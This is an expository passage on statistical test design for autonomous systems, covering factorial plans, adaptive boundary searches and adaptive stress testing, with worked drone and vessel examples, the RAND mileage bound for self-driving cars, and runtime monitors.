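Each region needs enough runs to fit its own model. With ten factors, even a straight-line trend has eleven coefficients, so four regions need at least 44 runs unless the tester has other information. Each split in the tree also uses only one factor. If the drone fails when wind and darkness together exceed some limit, the boundary runs diagonally and the tree has to approximate it with steps, each of which needs data on both sides. In the five-run example, no model could place the jump more precisely than between 5 and 7.5 m/s.

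The case that prompted the method shows how much data this can take. NASA was simulating a rocket booster that would glide back to Earth, and wanted to predict its lift from its speed and two angles. The engineers ran the simulator at 3,041 settings. Each run typically took five to twenty hours, so doing them one at a time would have taken roughly 1.7 to 7 years. A coarse first grid showed a sharp ridge near the speed of sound, so the engineers added two finer grids, mainly around that speed. They also knew that different physics applies above and below it. Someone testing a learned system would have to find such a ridge without that knowledge, and usually with more than three factors.

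*Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments* (2008) also uses the treed model to choose each new run. The program adds runs where predictions are uncertain, instead of relying on engineers to refine a grid by hand.

### Searching for an edge

With one factor and one threshold, an adaptive search can use the repeated midpoint tests described earlier, without a model. Seven tests locate the threshold within an interval covering 0.8% of the range, while a plan with equally spaced levels would need 129 levels for the same precision.

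This works only if the response crosses from good to bad exactly once. If it goes from good to bad, back to good and then to bad again, the search finds one of the three crossings and misses the other two. If the drone succeeds at both ends of the range, the search cannot start. Scatter can also mislead the search, because one wrong result early on sends it permanently into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of a misleading result, the chance that all seven are right is 70%.

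Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, extended the idea to several factors. They simulated an underwater vehicle that had to reach a waypoint about two kilometres away and return to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The six factors were the east and north positions of three square obstacles in its way. They searched for the performance boundaries between four possible outcomes, in which the vehicle reached both points, only the waypoint, only the recovery point, or neither.

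*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins's dissertation, describes the procedure. A program first runs a batch of random scenarios and fits a surrogate model to the results. It then generates many new candidates without running them and gives each a score:

score = (predicted slope)^g × (uncertainty)^v

The program simulates the candidates with the highest scores, refits the model and repeats. The tester uses *g* and *v* to set the balance between the slope, which leads the search towards boundaries, and the uncertainty, which leads it away from places it has already covered. Suppose one candidate has a slope of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 1 for both. With *g* = *v* = 1, they score 0.8 and 1, so the program chooses the second and explores an unfamiliar place. Raising *g* to 2 changes the scores to 6.4 and 1, so it chooses the first and refines a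 boundary it has already found.

For outcomes such as success and failure, the dissertation replaces the slope with the share of pairs among a candidate's nearest tested neighbours whose outcomes differ. If three of the five nearest runs succeeded and two failed, six of the ten pairs differ, which gives a value of 0.6. This version doesn't need a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs.

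Mullins and colleagues compared the Gaussian-process search with Latin hypercubes on artificial functions with known boundaries. The search covered nearly the whole boundary in less than half as many runs. However, it needed far more runs with three factors than with two, and they concede that it does not solve the underlying problem of exponential growth.

Recognising a boundary in the results was difficult too. The study used 15,000 Latin hypercube runs of the three-factor function to test two methods of picking out runs next to a boundary. One method made no false identifications but found only 60.5% of the runs that were next to a boundary. The other found 89.2%, but 16.2% of the runs it picked were not next to one. Real systems have no known boundaries to check against, so a tester would not see these errors.

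To cope with irrelevant factors, the dissertation's program also estimates how much each factor contributes to the outcome and narrows the range of those that seem unimportant, which concentrates the search on the rest. This again relies on effect sparsity. It also risks discarding a factor that matters only in combinations the search has not reached, just as a tester of Lloyd's wet clutch might have dropped grooving because its main effect was tiny.

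*Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) presents the clustering that groups scenarios by outcome. The program also returns pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes, and the small difference within each pair is a clue to what changed the vehicle's behaviour. A factorial effect averages over many runs, so it cannot isolate a single transition this way. A naval test facility used the program to design trials for a real underwater vehicle.

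*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) applies the idea to the state of the car instead of its surroundings. This suits systems whose response depends on the state they start in, such as the autopilots that could complete a lane change from the beginning but not from halfway through.

### Searching for the worst case

A tester may care more about the worst result the system can produce than about boundaries. Bayesian optimisation searches for that result by using the surrogate to choose the test with the largest expected increase in severity over the worst result so far.

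With the five landings above, it would choose a wind near 8.75 m/s, between the two bad landings, because the surrogate predicts an error of 10.3 m there. The true error is 9 m, so the tester learns nothing about the jump. A boundary search would choose a wind near 6.25 m/s, where the predicted slope is steep, and find an error of 9 m. That would narrow the threshold to between 5 and 6.25 m/s. The dissertation gives two reasons for not using optimisation. It aimed to find every boundary, not just the most extreme results, and a good scoring rule is difficult to design and usually suits only one system.

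Both kinds of search can fail on factors without a natural order. If the tester numbers five pad designs from 1 to 5, the surrogate treats design 1 as closer to design 2 than to design 5, even though the designs may not be related that way. Mak and Wu (2018), in *Analysis-of-marginal-Tail-Means (ATM)*, warn that methods adapted from continuous factors may perform poorly for this reason.

Mak and Wu also show that the best search strategy depends on how strongly the factors interact. One strategy averages the results for each level of each factor and combines the best levels, while the other takes the best run so far. They looked for the lowest value of a function with 3,125 possible settings and weak interactions. After 25 runs, the averaging strategy reached a mean of 2.13 and the other strategy 5.33, compared with a true minimum of 1.81. On a rougher function with only 125 settings, averaging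 settled on 11.41 even after every setting had been run, although the true minimum of 10.83 was among the results. A tester with a black box doesn't know in advance which kind of function it is, so Mak and Wu propose a method that adjusts between the two strategies as data come in.

These searches choose all the conditions before a simulated run starts. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) distinguishes them from searches that adapt at every step within a run. Adaptive stress testing adapts in this way, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to choose disturbances such as gusts or another driver's braking as the run unfolds. The score adds up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities and subtracts a large penalty if the system does not fail. The search therefore favours failures that are reasonably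 likely over those that need a long series of very unlikely events.

Suppose each second of a twenty-second landing has a 10% chance of a strong gust, and the drone crashes in one sequence with three strong gusts and another with six. The method ranks the first sequence higher because its probability, 0.1³ × 0.9¹⁷, is 729 times that of the second, 0.1⁶ × 0.9¹⁴. The method suits systems that react to their surroundings, which have too many possible sequences for a factorial plan to test. But the ranking is reliable only if the assumed gust probabilities are accurate, and one likely sequence does not show how often the drone would crash overall.

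Researchers are still developing such searches. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) takes its scenarios from crashes, which makes them realistic. However, human drivers caused most recorded crashes, and an autonomous car may fail in situations that people handle easily. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) draws on both boundary search and adaptive stress testing.

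### Outliers and boundaries in the 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense recommends automated outlier search and boundary testing in its guidebook on autonomous systems. Outlier search looks for results that differ greatly from the rest, for instance by counting how many standard deviations they lie from the mean. Boundary testing looks for places where the output changes rapidly. The guidebook lists Mullins and colleagues' tool among its resources.

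Outlier search works only for rare failures. If all successes give one result and all failures give another, failures lie more than three standard deviations from the mean only when they make up less than 10% of the runs. In the landing example, two of five landings are bad, so the bad landings lie only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. Adaptive search makes failures even harder to detect as outliers, because it concentrates runs on them until they are no longer unusual. A tester should therefore judge each run against a fixed requirement, such as a maximum landing error.

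The guidebook says the method lets testers efficiently characterise the safe and effective regions within the full operating environment. The experiments by Mullins and colleagues support this claim for a few factors, but not for the billions of combinations the guidebook describes elsewhere.

### What a search can miss

A search does better than random testing only if testers can tell how close each successful run came to failing. The earlier hazard occurs in only one of 1,024 combinations of ten conditions. If the other 1,023 runs all produce the same success, their results can't guide the search, and it needs about 512 runs on average, the same as testing the combinations in random order. If each adverse condition visibly reduces a safety margin, a tester can add the conditions one at a time and reach the failure in eleven runs. This is another reason to record the internal scores of a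 black box.

Only some emergent failures give a warning that a search can follow. In the model of two dependent networks, the working share falls from 96% to 37% before the collapse, so a search that follows it downwards will reach the threshold. But four drones can block one another at a crossing even when every smaller group gets through, so tests of smaller groups give no warning. Rewarding small distances between drones can even lead the search away from this deadlock, because the search will favour close passes and the deadlocked drones hover safely apart.

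Counting failures can also make a search look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 random runs produce 80 failures from two faults, and 1,000 runs chosen by a search produce 900 failures from one fault. The search produced about eleven times as many failures but found half as many faults. Comparing by type of fault, as Klück and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Grouping similar failures helps distinguish faults, but two faults can occur in similar scenarios, and one fault can appear in scenarios that look different. It is more reliable to repair one fault and repeat all the failed runs. Any runs that still fail have at least one other cause.

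A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a fault exists, and that the search would find it 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a fault is still 0.2/0.7, or 29%. In practice, testers don't know the search's detection rate. They can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones.

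### When the simulator is wrong

Adaptive searches usually need hundreds or thousands of runs, so testers carry them out in simulation. The guidebook lists the need for sufficiently representative simulations as one of the method's limitations. A search can make this problem worse, because an error in the simulator may look exactly like the sharp change the search is designed to find.

NASA's booster simulator sometimes stopped at a wrong solution, which left an isolated spike in the predicted lift and noisy patches elsewhere. The engineers suspected numerical errors but could not rule out that some of the instability was real. A search for steep slopes would have used many of its runs there. Gramacy and Lee's model smooths over isolated spikes, but a tester who smooths too much may also remove a real, narrow failure.

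Because simulators can be slow, Mullins trained neural networks to imitate the vehicle's decision software so that scenarios could run faster than real time. A search that uses the imitation finds the imitation's boundaries, which may differ from those of the original software, so the tester has to repeat the important cases with the original.

The Department of Defense advises testers to compare simulated and live results in both average and spread. This comparison is difficult near a boundary, where results are most sensitive to small errors in the simulator. Suppose the error in the simulated wind threshold is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. A live landing 0.1 m/s beyond the simulated threshold then has only a 58% chance of turning out as predicted, compared with 98% for one that is 1 m/s beyond it. A single disagreement close to the boundary is therefore weak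 evidence about the simulator's accuracy. Live runs at several distances on both sides show whether the threshold has shifted or does not exist in the real system.

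## Where do factorial plans still work for autonomous systems?

Several teams have used factorial plans on autonomous vehicles, mostly in simulation, and one found failures that its company's usual tests would have missed. *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of an unmanned surface vessel built by the Norwegian company KONGSBERG. On a search-and-rescue mission, the vessel has to find a ship that has sent a distress call but may not be where it reported. The response was whether the vessel detected the ship. The researchers were looking for unwanted weak emergent behaviour, meaning combinations of conditions under which the vessel fails in simulation although experts would not expect it to.

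They worked in stages, using the company's simulator:

| Stage | Factors and levels | Runs | Ship missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 12 factors, two levels | 16 | 10 |
| Second screening, low-resolution camera | 6 factors, five levels | 25 | 1 |
| Second screening, high-resolution camera | 6 factors, five levels | 25 | 7 |
| Close-up, low-resolution camera | 6 factors, two levels | 8 | 1 |
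| Close-up, high-resolution camera | 6 factors, two levels | 8 | 6 |
| Full factorial of the same close-up | 6 factors, two levels | 64 | 40 |

In the first screening, six of the twelve factors had an effect. An equation with only main effects explained 93% of the variation. That is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that its coefficients were trustworthy, because twelve factors with no influence would on average explain 12/15 = 80% of the variation in sixteen runs. The plan also has resolution III, so each main effect is mixed with four or five of the 66 two-factor interactions.

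After consulting experts, the researchers kept six factors: wind, wave height, visibility, and the ship's position, heading and speed. A full five-level plan would have taken 5⁶ = 15,625 runs for each camera. They instead used an orthogonal array of 25 runs, a balanced fraction in which every pair of levels of any two factors occurs exactly once. The high-resolution camera was much less reliable than the low-resolution one, and the researchers recommended changing either its design or its operating procedures.

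According to Haugen and colleagues, a tester who started from the most favourable conditions and changed one at a time would have found none of the failures, which is a strong argument for factorial methods. The whole study took 259 tests, compared with 52,315 for the full factorials. That comparison exaggerates the saving, however, because few testers would consider running 15,625 combinations. A comparison with 259 runs of a space-filling or adaptive plan would be more useful, but the study did not include one.

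### A failure six metres wide

The results for the low-resolution camera suggested that the vessel would succeed throughout its operating range. In the close-up, the researchers then found a failure inside the region they had assumed was safe. They surrounded the failing point with smaller and smaller eight-run plans. All eight runs succeeded when they moved every factor by 0.16% of its range (6.4 m for the ship's position), but all eight failed when they moved every factor by 0.08%.

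The estimated probability of failure in the surrounding area is 0.8% to 1.6%, which matches the ratio of the widths along a single factor (0.08/10 and 0.16/10). If the failure region were that narrow in all six factors, it would fill at most 0.016⁶ of the area, or about two parts in a hundred billion, and eight runs would almost never hit it by chance. The region may instead be narrow in only one or two factors, there may be many such regions, or the simulator may produce isolated errors. Repeated runs gave the same result, so randomness in the simulation doesn't explain it.

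The eight-run plans cannot show which factor makes the region narrow, because every run moves all six factors away from the failing point. Changing one factor at a time would work better here and would take about a dozen runs.

The close-up of the high-resolution camera shows a different limitation. Its eight runs form four pairs:

| Wind | Waves | Ship's distance from its reported position | Result of both runs |
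|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0 m | 2.75 km | detected |
| 8 m/s | 3 m | 3.55 km | missed |
| 12 m/s | 0 m | 3.55 km | missed |
| 12 m/s | 3 m | 2.75 km | missed |

Wind, waves and distance each seem to lower the detection rate from 50% to zero. But the effect of distance is aliased with the interaction of wind and waves, much as payload was in the delivery drone's half fraction. The vessel may need only light wind and a flat sea, or it may need any two of the three favourable conditions. Both explanations fit all eight results, but the first predicts 16 detections in the full 64-run plan and the second predicts 32. The researchers ran that plan and found 24, so neither is complete. Their regression also showed higher-order interactions, which they had expected to be insignificant when they chose the small arrays.

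The choice of levels and the simulator limited what the study could find. In the second screening, neighbouring levels were 5 m/s apart for wind and 1 km apart for position, so a failure between them could go unnoticed. Haugen and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty in the result is as large as these steps, and that the result is sensitive to nonlinear responses. In the simulator, wind and waves always came from straight ahead, and the ship always lay at right angles to the vessel's heading. The company calibrates the simulator with tests at sea, but a test plan run on it can reveal only interactions that its programmers included.

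Haugen, Muller and Kokkula (2024), in *A Procedure for Exploring Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior in Complex Systems*, turn the approach into a general procedure in which testers run a coarse plan, fit a regression, choose an interesting region and repeat. They cite an earlier study in which designed experiments were 5 to 50 times as effective as a company's existing tests at detecting unwanted behaviour, though the testers already expected that behaviour. They warn that omitting an important factor can make the testing useless.

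### Ninety-six runs against a hundred

A factorial plan is easiest to justify for a single function with a measurable response. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety process behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Factor screening is an early step in this process. Their example looks at how far away one sensor channel detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane:

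| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset of the other vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Angle of the other vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| Speed of the car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
| Rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

The one-factor-at-a-time plan used 100 runs, 20 at each of five settings. The full factorial plan used 96 runs, six at each of 16 settings. Both plans detected the effects of offset and speed, but only the factorial plan detected the effect of angle and its interaction with speed. The factorial plan's confidence intervals were also about 33% narrower.

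The data came from a formula, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 1:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + scatter

Here x₁ is offset, x₂ is angle and x₃ is speed, each coded as −1 or +1, and rain has no effect. The one-factor-at-a-time tester changes the angle only at low speed. With x₃ = −1, the terms −2x₂ and +2x₂ cancel, so the angle appears not to matter. The tester also estimates the speed coefficient as 5 instead of 3. For an angled vehicle at high speed with the smaller offset, the tester predicts 9, but the formula gives 1.

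As in the example of the four landings, the factorial plan uses all its runs for every estimate, so each coefficient has a standard error of 1/√96 = 0.10. The other plan compares two groups of 20, so its standard error is 1/√40 = 0.16, and it would need 240 runs to match the factorial plan's precision.

Werling and colleagues generated the example's data from an equation that satisfies the assumptions of a factorial plan. The example therefore shows that such a plan is better when those assumptions hold, but it can't be used to test them. The researchers point out that narrow confidence intervals do not show that an equation fits, and they recommend a separate lack-of-fit test.

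Their choice of response also helps. They measure detection distance rather than whether the car detected the vehicle in time, because a slightly late detection may still reduce the speed of a collision. The vessel study recorded only success or failure, so its results could not show how close a successful run came to failing.

### Two drones and one search area

In their US Air Force thesis, *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Cheney and King (2020) applied factorial methods to cooperation between drones. One or two simulated drones searched an area for targets and then flew lower to confirm them. Cheney and King compared three levels of cooperation between two drones: dividing the area between them, confirming each other's targets immediately, or weighing distance, fuel and search progress before deciding which drone should go.

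The first plan was a 12-run Plackett–Burman screening of eight factors. Speed dominated the results because flying at 15 m/s used too much fuel, so the researchers lowered the top speed to 10 m/s. They also fixed the altitude and the camera's field of view, which limits the later results to those settings. That left six factors: speed, two measures of sensor accuracy, the size of the search area, and the numbers of real and false targets.

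A 64-run full factorial then showed interactions, curvature and lack of fit. The researchers replaced it with an 80-run plan that added centre points and a third level for every factor. They ran this plan twice for the single drone and twice for each level of cooperation, for a total of 640 runs. They fitted quadratic equations to several responses, tested them for lack of fit and examined the residuals. For the single drone, they found no adequate equation for the share of the area covered, so they dropped that response.

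The two-drone equations passed the tests. The researchers then used them to choose the best settings for three environments and ran one new simulated mission for each:

| Environment | Area covered, predicted and simulated | Mission time, predicted and simulated | Correct confirmations, predicted and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets | 99.8%, 91.5% | 11.5 min, 13.9 min | 64.8%, 55.6% |
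| Moderate number | 104.1%, 104.6% | 12.3 min, 13.9 min | 56.8%, 20.0% |
| Few targets | 107.7%, 107.1% | 11.8 min, 6.8 min | 35.1%, 0% |

(The area measure can exceed 100%.)

The predictions are good for area covered and poor for confirmations, but a single mission is a weak test of an average. The environment with few targets contained one real target and one false one. The drones mistook the real target for a false one, so neither flew down to confirm it and the mission ended early. The predicted average of 11.8 minutes may not match missions with that flight or missions without it. Repeating the mission thirty times would have shown whether the average was right.

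For the environment with few targets, the equations selected the least accurate sensor the researchers had tested, which is another reason to doubt the equations. The choice may result from how the researchers weighted mission time against accuracy, but an engineer would want to know the reason before buying the sensor.

Cheney and King had already found the most striking emergent behaviour without a factorial plan, while adjusting the rules for cooperation. A drone would switch to confirming a target, switch away, then switch back, and end up halfway between its two goals. They removed this behaviour by adjusting the rules, so the experiment measured a system they had already debugged informally.

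### Which plan for which drone experiment

Testers can also choose a plan by the kind of experiment they are running. Jablonski, Jablonski and colleagues (2022), in *The Design of Swarm Experiments*, a US Army presentation to a systems engineering workshop, make these recommendations:

| | Factorial or optimal plan | Space-filling plan | Hybrid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | high, as in live tests and very noisy simulations | low, or high if repeats are possible | low to medium |
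| Available runs | typically 10 to 50 different settings | at least ten times the number of factors | low to medium |
| Expected response | simple enough for linear regression | complex and nonlinear | in between |

Factorial plans suit noisy live tests because runs at the extremes of each factor produce the largest differences, which are easier to distinguish from the scatter. A hybrid plan might start with a fractional factorial and add runs between those extremes.

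The table has no column for a live test with few runs, high scatter and a complex response, a situation many testers of autonomous systems face. The tester also has to know what response to expect before choosing a plan. Jablonski and colleagues offer the table as advice and present no experiments comparing the three types of plan. A tester could apply it in two steps, first exploring the response in simulation, then using a small factorial plan for live tests in a region where the response looks simple.

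### Why the 2025 guidebook still recommends statistical design

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes test coverage as the most important challenge that statistical test design can address. The guidebook warns that black-box components may have no physics model to predict their outputs, and concludes that testers therefore need comprehensive tests of the whole system. Testers can't run every combination, so they need a defensible way to choose which ones to test, and that choice matters more when there is no physics model.

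A balanced plan ensures that no listed factor stays fixed by accident and that no two listed factors always change together. This holds even if the response jumps, because only predicting results between runs, not choosing the runs, needs the response to change gradually.

The recommendation also covers much more than factorial plans, including testable hypotheses, Bayesian updating, surrogate models, comparisons with live data, and sequential testing, in which earlier results determine later runs. The Department of Defense acknowledges that large numbers of factors remain a problem and suggests dividing the state space, combining related factors or increasing the number of runs. These suggestions are reasonable, but the department defines coverage too generously, as the range of conditions under which the system is "understood". A test plan shows which conditions the tester tried, and understanding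 how the system behaves in other conditions takes further evidence.

### When the assumptions are most plausible

The successful applications reduced the problem to a few factors before relying on an equation. BMW's example has four factors, and the vessel and drone studies each ended up with six. Six factors at two levels each give 64 combinations, so testers can run all of them and avoid aliasing. The results then apply only at the values where the omitted factors were fixed.

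Narrow ranges help when the response is smooth. If the slope of the response changes by at most *M* per unit of a factor, a straight line between two levels a distance *h* apart is wrong by at most *Mh*²/8, so halving the range reduces the maximum error to a quarter. If the response jumps, narrowing the range only makes it less likely that the jump lies inside. In the high-resolution vessel tests, performance changed somewhere between 2 and 4 km, and even the close-up of positions from 2.75 to 3.55 km included both successes and failures.

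Factorial plans are best suited to functions with few variables and a known physical basis. For example, the time a drone needs to search an area is roughly the area divided by the product of its speed and the width of the strip it can see. This formula is smooth but not linear, so a straight line between 5 and 10 m/s overestimates the search time at 7.5 m/s by 12.5%. Testing a third speed can correct this error. There is no such formula for the drone's decision to interrupt the search and confirm a target.

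Averages are also easier to predict than single outcomes. Mission planners can use an average search time even if individual missions vary, but a tester assessing safety needs to know about the rare mission that goes badly.

Errors matter least in early screening, because later tests can correct them. Haugen and colleagues recommend their method when resources are limited and the system is not safety-critical. Werling and colleagues use screening in a safety-critical project but follow it with further modelling and simulation. If in doubt about a factor, they keep it or run more experiments. They also keep a weak factor if it affects several sensors, because sensors meant to back each other up could then fail together.

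### Checks that can expose a failure

A centre point can detect a large jump along one factor. But if the tester then adds a squared term, the new equation can hide the jump again, as it did for the two dependent networks. The centre point would also miss a narrow failure region elsewhere, such as the band of glare between the tested levels, or a failure that occurs only when several factors are at their extremes.

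A lack-of-fit test checks whether the average results at each setting differ from the equation's predictions by more than the scatter among repeated runs would explain. Suppose the tester flies the four corners and the centre four times each, and the average error at the centre is 0.75 m above the prediction. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the gap is 2.7 times its standard error, which is enough to reject the equation. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the same gap is only 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to reject the equation.

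More scatter therefore makes the test easier to pass. This is a particular problem near a threshold, where repeated runs may split between good and bad outcomes. If half the landings at every setting miss by 1 m and half by 9 m, the standard deviation is 4 m and even a gap of 4 m would pass. Passing the test shows only that it detected no missing higher-order effects, although Cheney and King took their results to suggest that none were missing. The test also gives no information about a jump that lies entirely between the tested levels.

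Confirmation runs, which the tester does not use to fit the equation, can reveal errors between levels. They should include randomly chosen settings as well as the predicted best ones. If a failure fills 8% of the factor space, three random runs will all miss it 78% of the time, and the tester needs 36 for a 95% chance of hitting it. For the vessel's tiny failure region, no practical number of random runs would be enough. Even a run inside a failure region can succeed if the system fails there only occasionally.

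Follow-up runs can separate aliased effects. In the high-resolution vessel tests, eight more runs with every level reversed would include light wind and a flat sea with the ship 3.55 km away, a combination missing from the first eight. Together, the two sets would separate the main effects from two-factor interactions, but not from three-factor interactions, and they would not separate all the two-factor interactions from one another. A failure that needs several conditions at once could therefore still mislead the tester. Because the new runs use the same levels as the first eight, they also would not reveal any change in behaviour between those levels.

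A system with memory can pass all four checks if the tester starts every run in the same state. For example, some groups of language-model agents would have passed if they had always started evenly divided.

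## What can testers claim about conditions they did not test?

A tester can make one kind of claim about untested conditions without assuming anything about the shape of the response. It requires a different way of choosing runs. Instead of setting wind and light to fixed levels, the tester draws each run independently and at random from the conditions that the system will meet in use. If the system fails in a share *p* of those conditions, the probability that *n* runs all succeed is

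(1 − p)^n

When this probability falls to 5%, a tester who has seen *n* successes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. For small *p*, this takes about 3/*p* runs.

| Failure | Share of use | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A band such as the glare example, if use is spread evenly | 8% | 36 |
| One landing in a thousand | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Six independent factors, each in a particular fifth of its range | 0.0064% | about 46,800 |
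| One landing in a million | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass the trial at most one time in twenty.

The number of runs does not depend on the number of factors. The tester needs 2,995 landings to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, whether three or three hundred conditions matter. The grid that guaranteed the response at every setting needed almost ten million runs for ten factors, even for the gentlest response. The tester now needs fewer runs because the claim is only about how often the system fails, not about any particular setting.

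The tester also does not need a complete list of factors if the runs take place in real use, because wet pads, shadows and unusual shades of red then turn up as often as they do in service. A simulator does not protect against missing factors in this way, because it can vary only what its programmers included.

Runs from a factorial plan or a failure search do not count towards the bound, because the tester picked their settings for other reasons. A pass is also weaker evidence if earlier versions of the software failed. Suppose a tester changes the software after every failure and restarts the test, but the failure rate stays at one in a thousand. Each new version still has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995 landings, and the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 40%. Testers should therefore report how many earlier versions failed.

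### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this bound is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

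Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Crashes of all kinds are much more common, at 190 reported per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars crash no more often than that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate, before cars go on sale, that they are safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

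The size of the fleet was part of the obstacle. At the same pace, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but the public would already be sharing the road with large numbers of them.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares the RAND estimate with those of Mobileye and Volvo, which also ran to billions of miles. It objects that all three used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. After one crash, the normal approximation gives an upper limit of 2.6 expected crashes, while the exact figure is 4.7. After none, it gives a limit of zero, which would mean that the car never crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the exact formula above.

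A more basic criticism is that the bound ignores everything engineers knew before the first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers from someone who co-wrote a follow-up to the RAND report, argues that testers should ask how much driving adds to their earlier confidence. If design reviews and simulation justify 90% confidence that a drone practically never fails, and the only alternative is that it fails in at least one landing in a thousand, then 1,000 landings without a failure raise that confidence to 96%. The bound alone would give only 63% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Most of the 96% comes from the initial 90%, which somebody has to justify.

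The same message defends the simple bound as a check on exaggerated safety claims. The bound assumes that nothing changes, so every mile is relevant. A claim that fails even under this generous assumption will also fail under a realistic one, and developers still make such claims.

### When nobody knows the conditions of use

In 2016, a member of that mailing list calculated that a hundred cars could match the human crash rate by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) added, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

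Suppose a delivery drone fails on every landing in fog and on no others. If one landing in 2,000 takes place in fog, a test of 2,995 random landings has a 22% chance of including no foggy ones. The tester then sees no failures and reports a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.05%. On a coast where one landing in ten takes place in fog, fog is 200 times as common and the same drone fails 10% of the time. In general, if no condition becomes more than *r* times as common as before, the failure rate can rise at most *r*-fold. If the new use includes a condition that never occurred in the old use, the old failure rate sets no limit on the new one.

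The bound also does not show where failures occur. A rate of 0.1% could mean occasional failures at any address, or a failure on every delivery to one address in a thousand.

Sparrow and colleagues reject statistical sampling for advanced autonomous systems because testers are unlikely to know the distribution of conditions, even without an adversary. Past frequencies are a poor guide when an enemy is looking for weak spots, and a system that keeps learning may reach internal states that nobody can predict. This is a sound objection to estimating a single overall failure rate, but it does not make random sampling useless.

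A tester can restrict the conditions in which the system may operate, for instance to surveyed pads, daylight and winds below 8 m/s. Such a restriction can also exclude fog if somebody reliably detects it before take-off. The restrictions do not establish how often each permitted condition will occur.

If testers know the new mix of conditions, they can reweight old results to match it, as long as they tested every condition in the mix. Suppose a test has 400 landings, half in bright light and half in dim, with no failures in bright light and four in dim. The raw failure rate is 1%. If only a tenth of real deliveries happen in dim light, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%. This estimate is less precise than one from 400 landings drawn from the real mix. Each bright landing now carries nine times the weight of a dim one, so the test is worth only about 244 such landings.

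Testers need to know less if they report each condition separately. Three two-level factors give eight combinations, and 59 landings without a failure at each (472 in all) show with 95% confidence, for each combination, that its failure rate is below 5%. If all eight limits hold, any mixture of the combinations also fails less than 5% of the time, whatever the proportions. Because each limit could be wrong, the confidence that all eight hold at once is only about 66%, and raising it to 95% takes 99 landings per combination, or 792 in all. Testers can therefore use a factorial plan without interpolation by fixing the listed factors and letting everything else vary as it does in service.

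Within each combination, though, the tester still relies on randomly drawn conditions. An adversary who can choose the exact angle of the sun can pick one at which the system performs worse than its average over all angles. This part of the objection by Sparrow and colleagues still holds for military systems.

### Monitors and backup controllers

The failure rate may stay uncertain for a long time, so a designer can use runtime assurance to make failures less harmful. The Department of Defense describes the runtime monitor as a deterministic wrapper with the authority to bring the system to a fail-safe condition. Porter and colleagues describe software that the US Air Force was developing for flight tests. If a drone enters forbidden conditions, such as airspace outside a virtual fence, the safety software takes over from the experimental software.

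This replaces a question about learned decisions with one about physics. A drone that approaches the fence at 8 m/s, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² travels 4 m before braking and 8 m while braking, so the monitor has to intervene at least 12 m before the fence. Engineers understand how speed, payload and wind determine this distance, and testers can measure it with a small factorial plan.

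A monitor can also reduce the number of runs. A tester needs about 300,000 landings to show directly that fewer than one in 100,000 ends outside the fence. With a monitor, 2,995 ordinary landings can show that the software commands an exit less than once in 1,000 landings, and 299 forced exit commands can show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 100. Together, these 3,294 runs give the same limit with at least 90% confidence. The calculation is valid only if the forced commands resemble the real ones and the software and monitor do not share a weakness.

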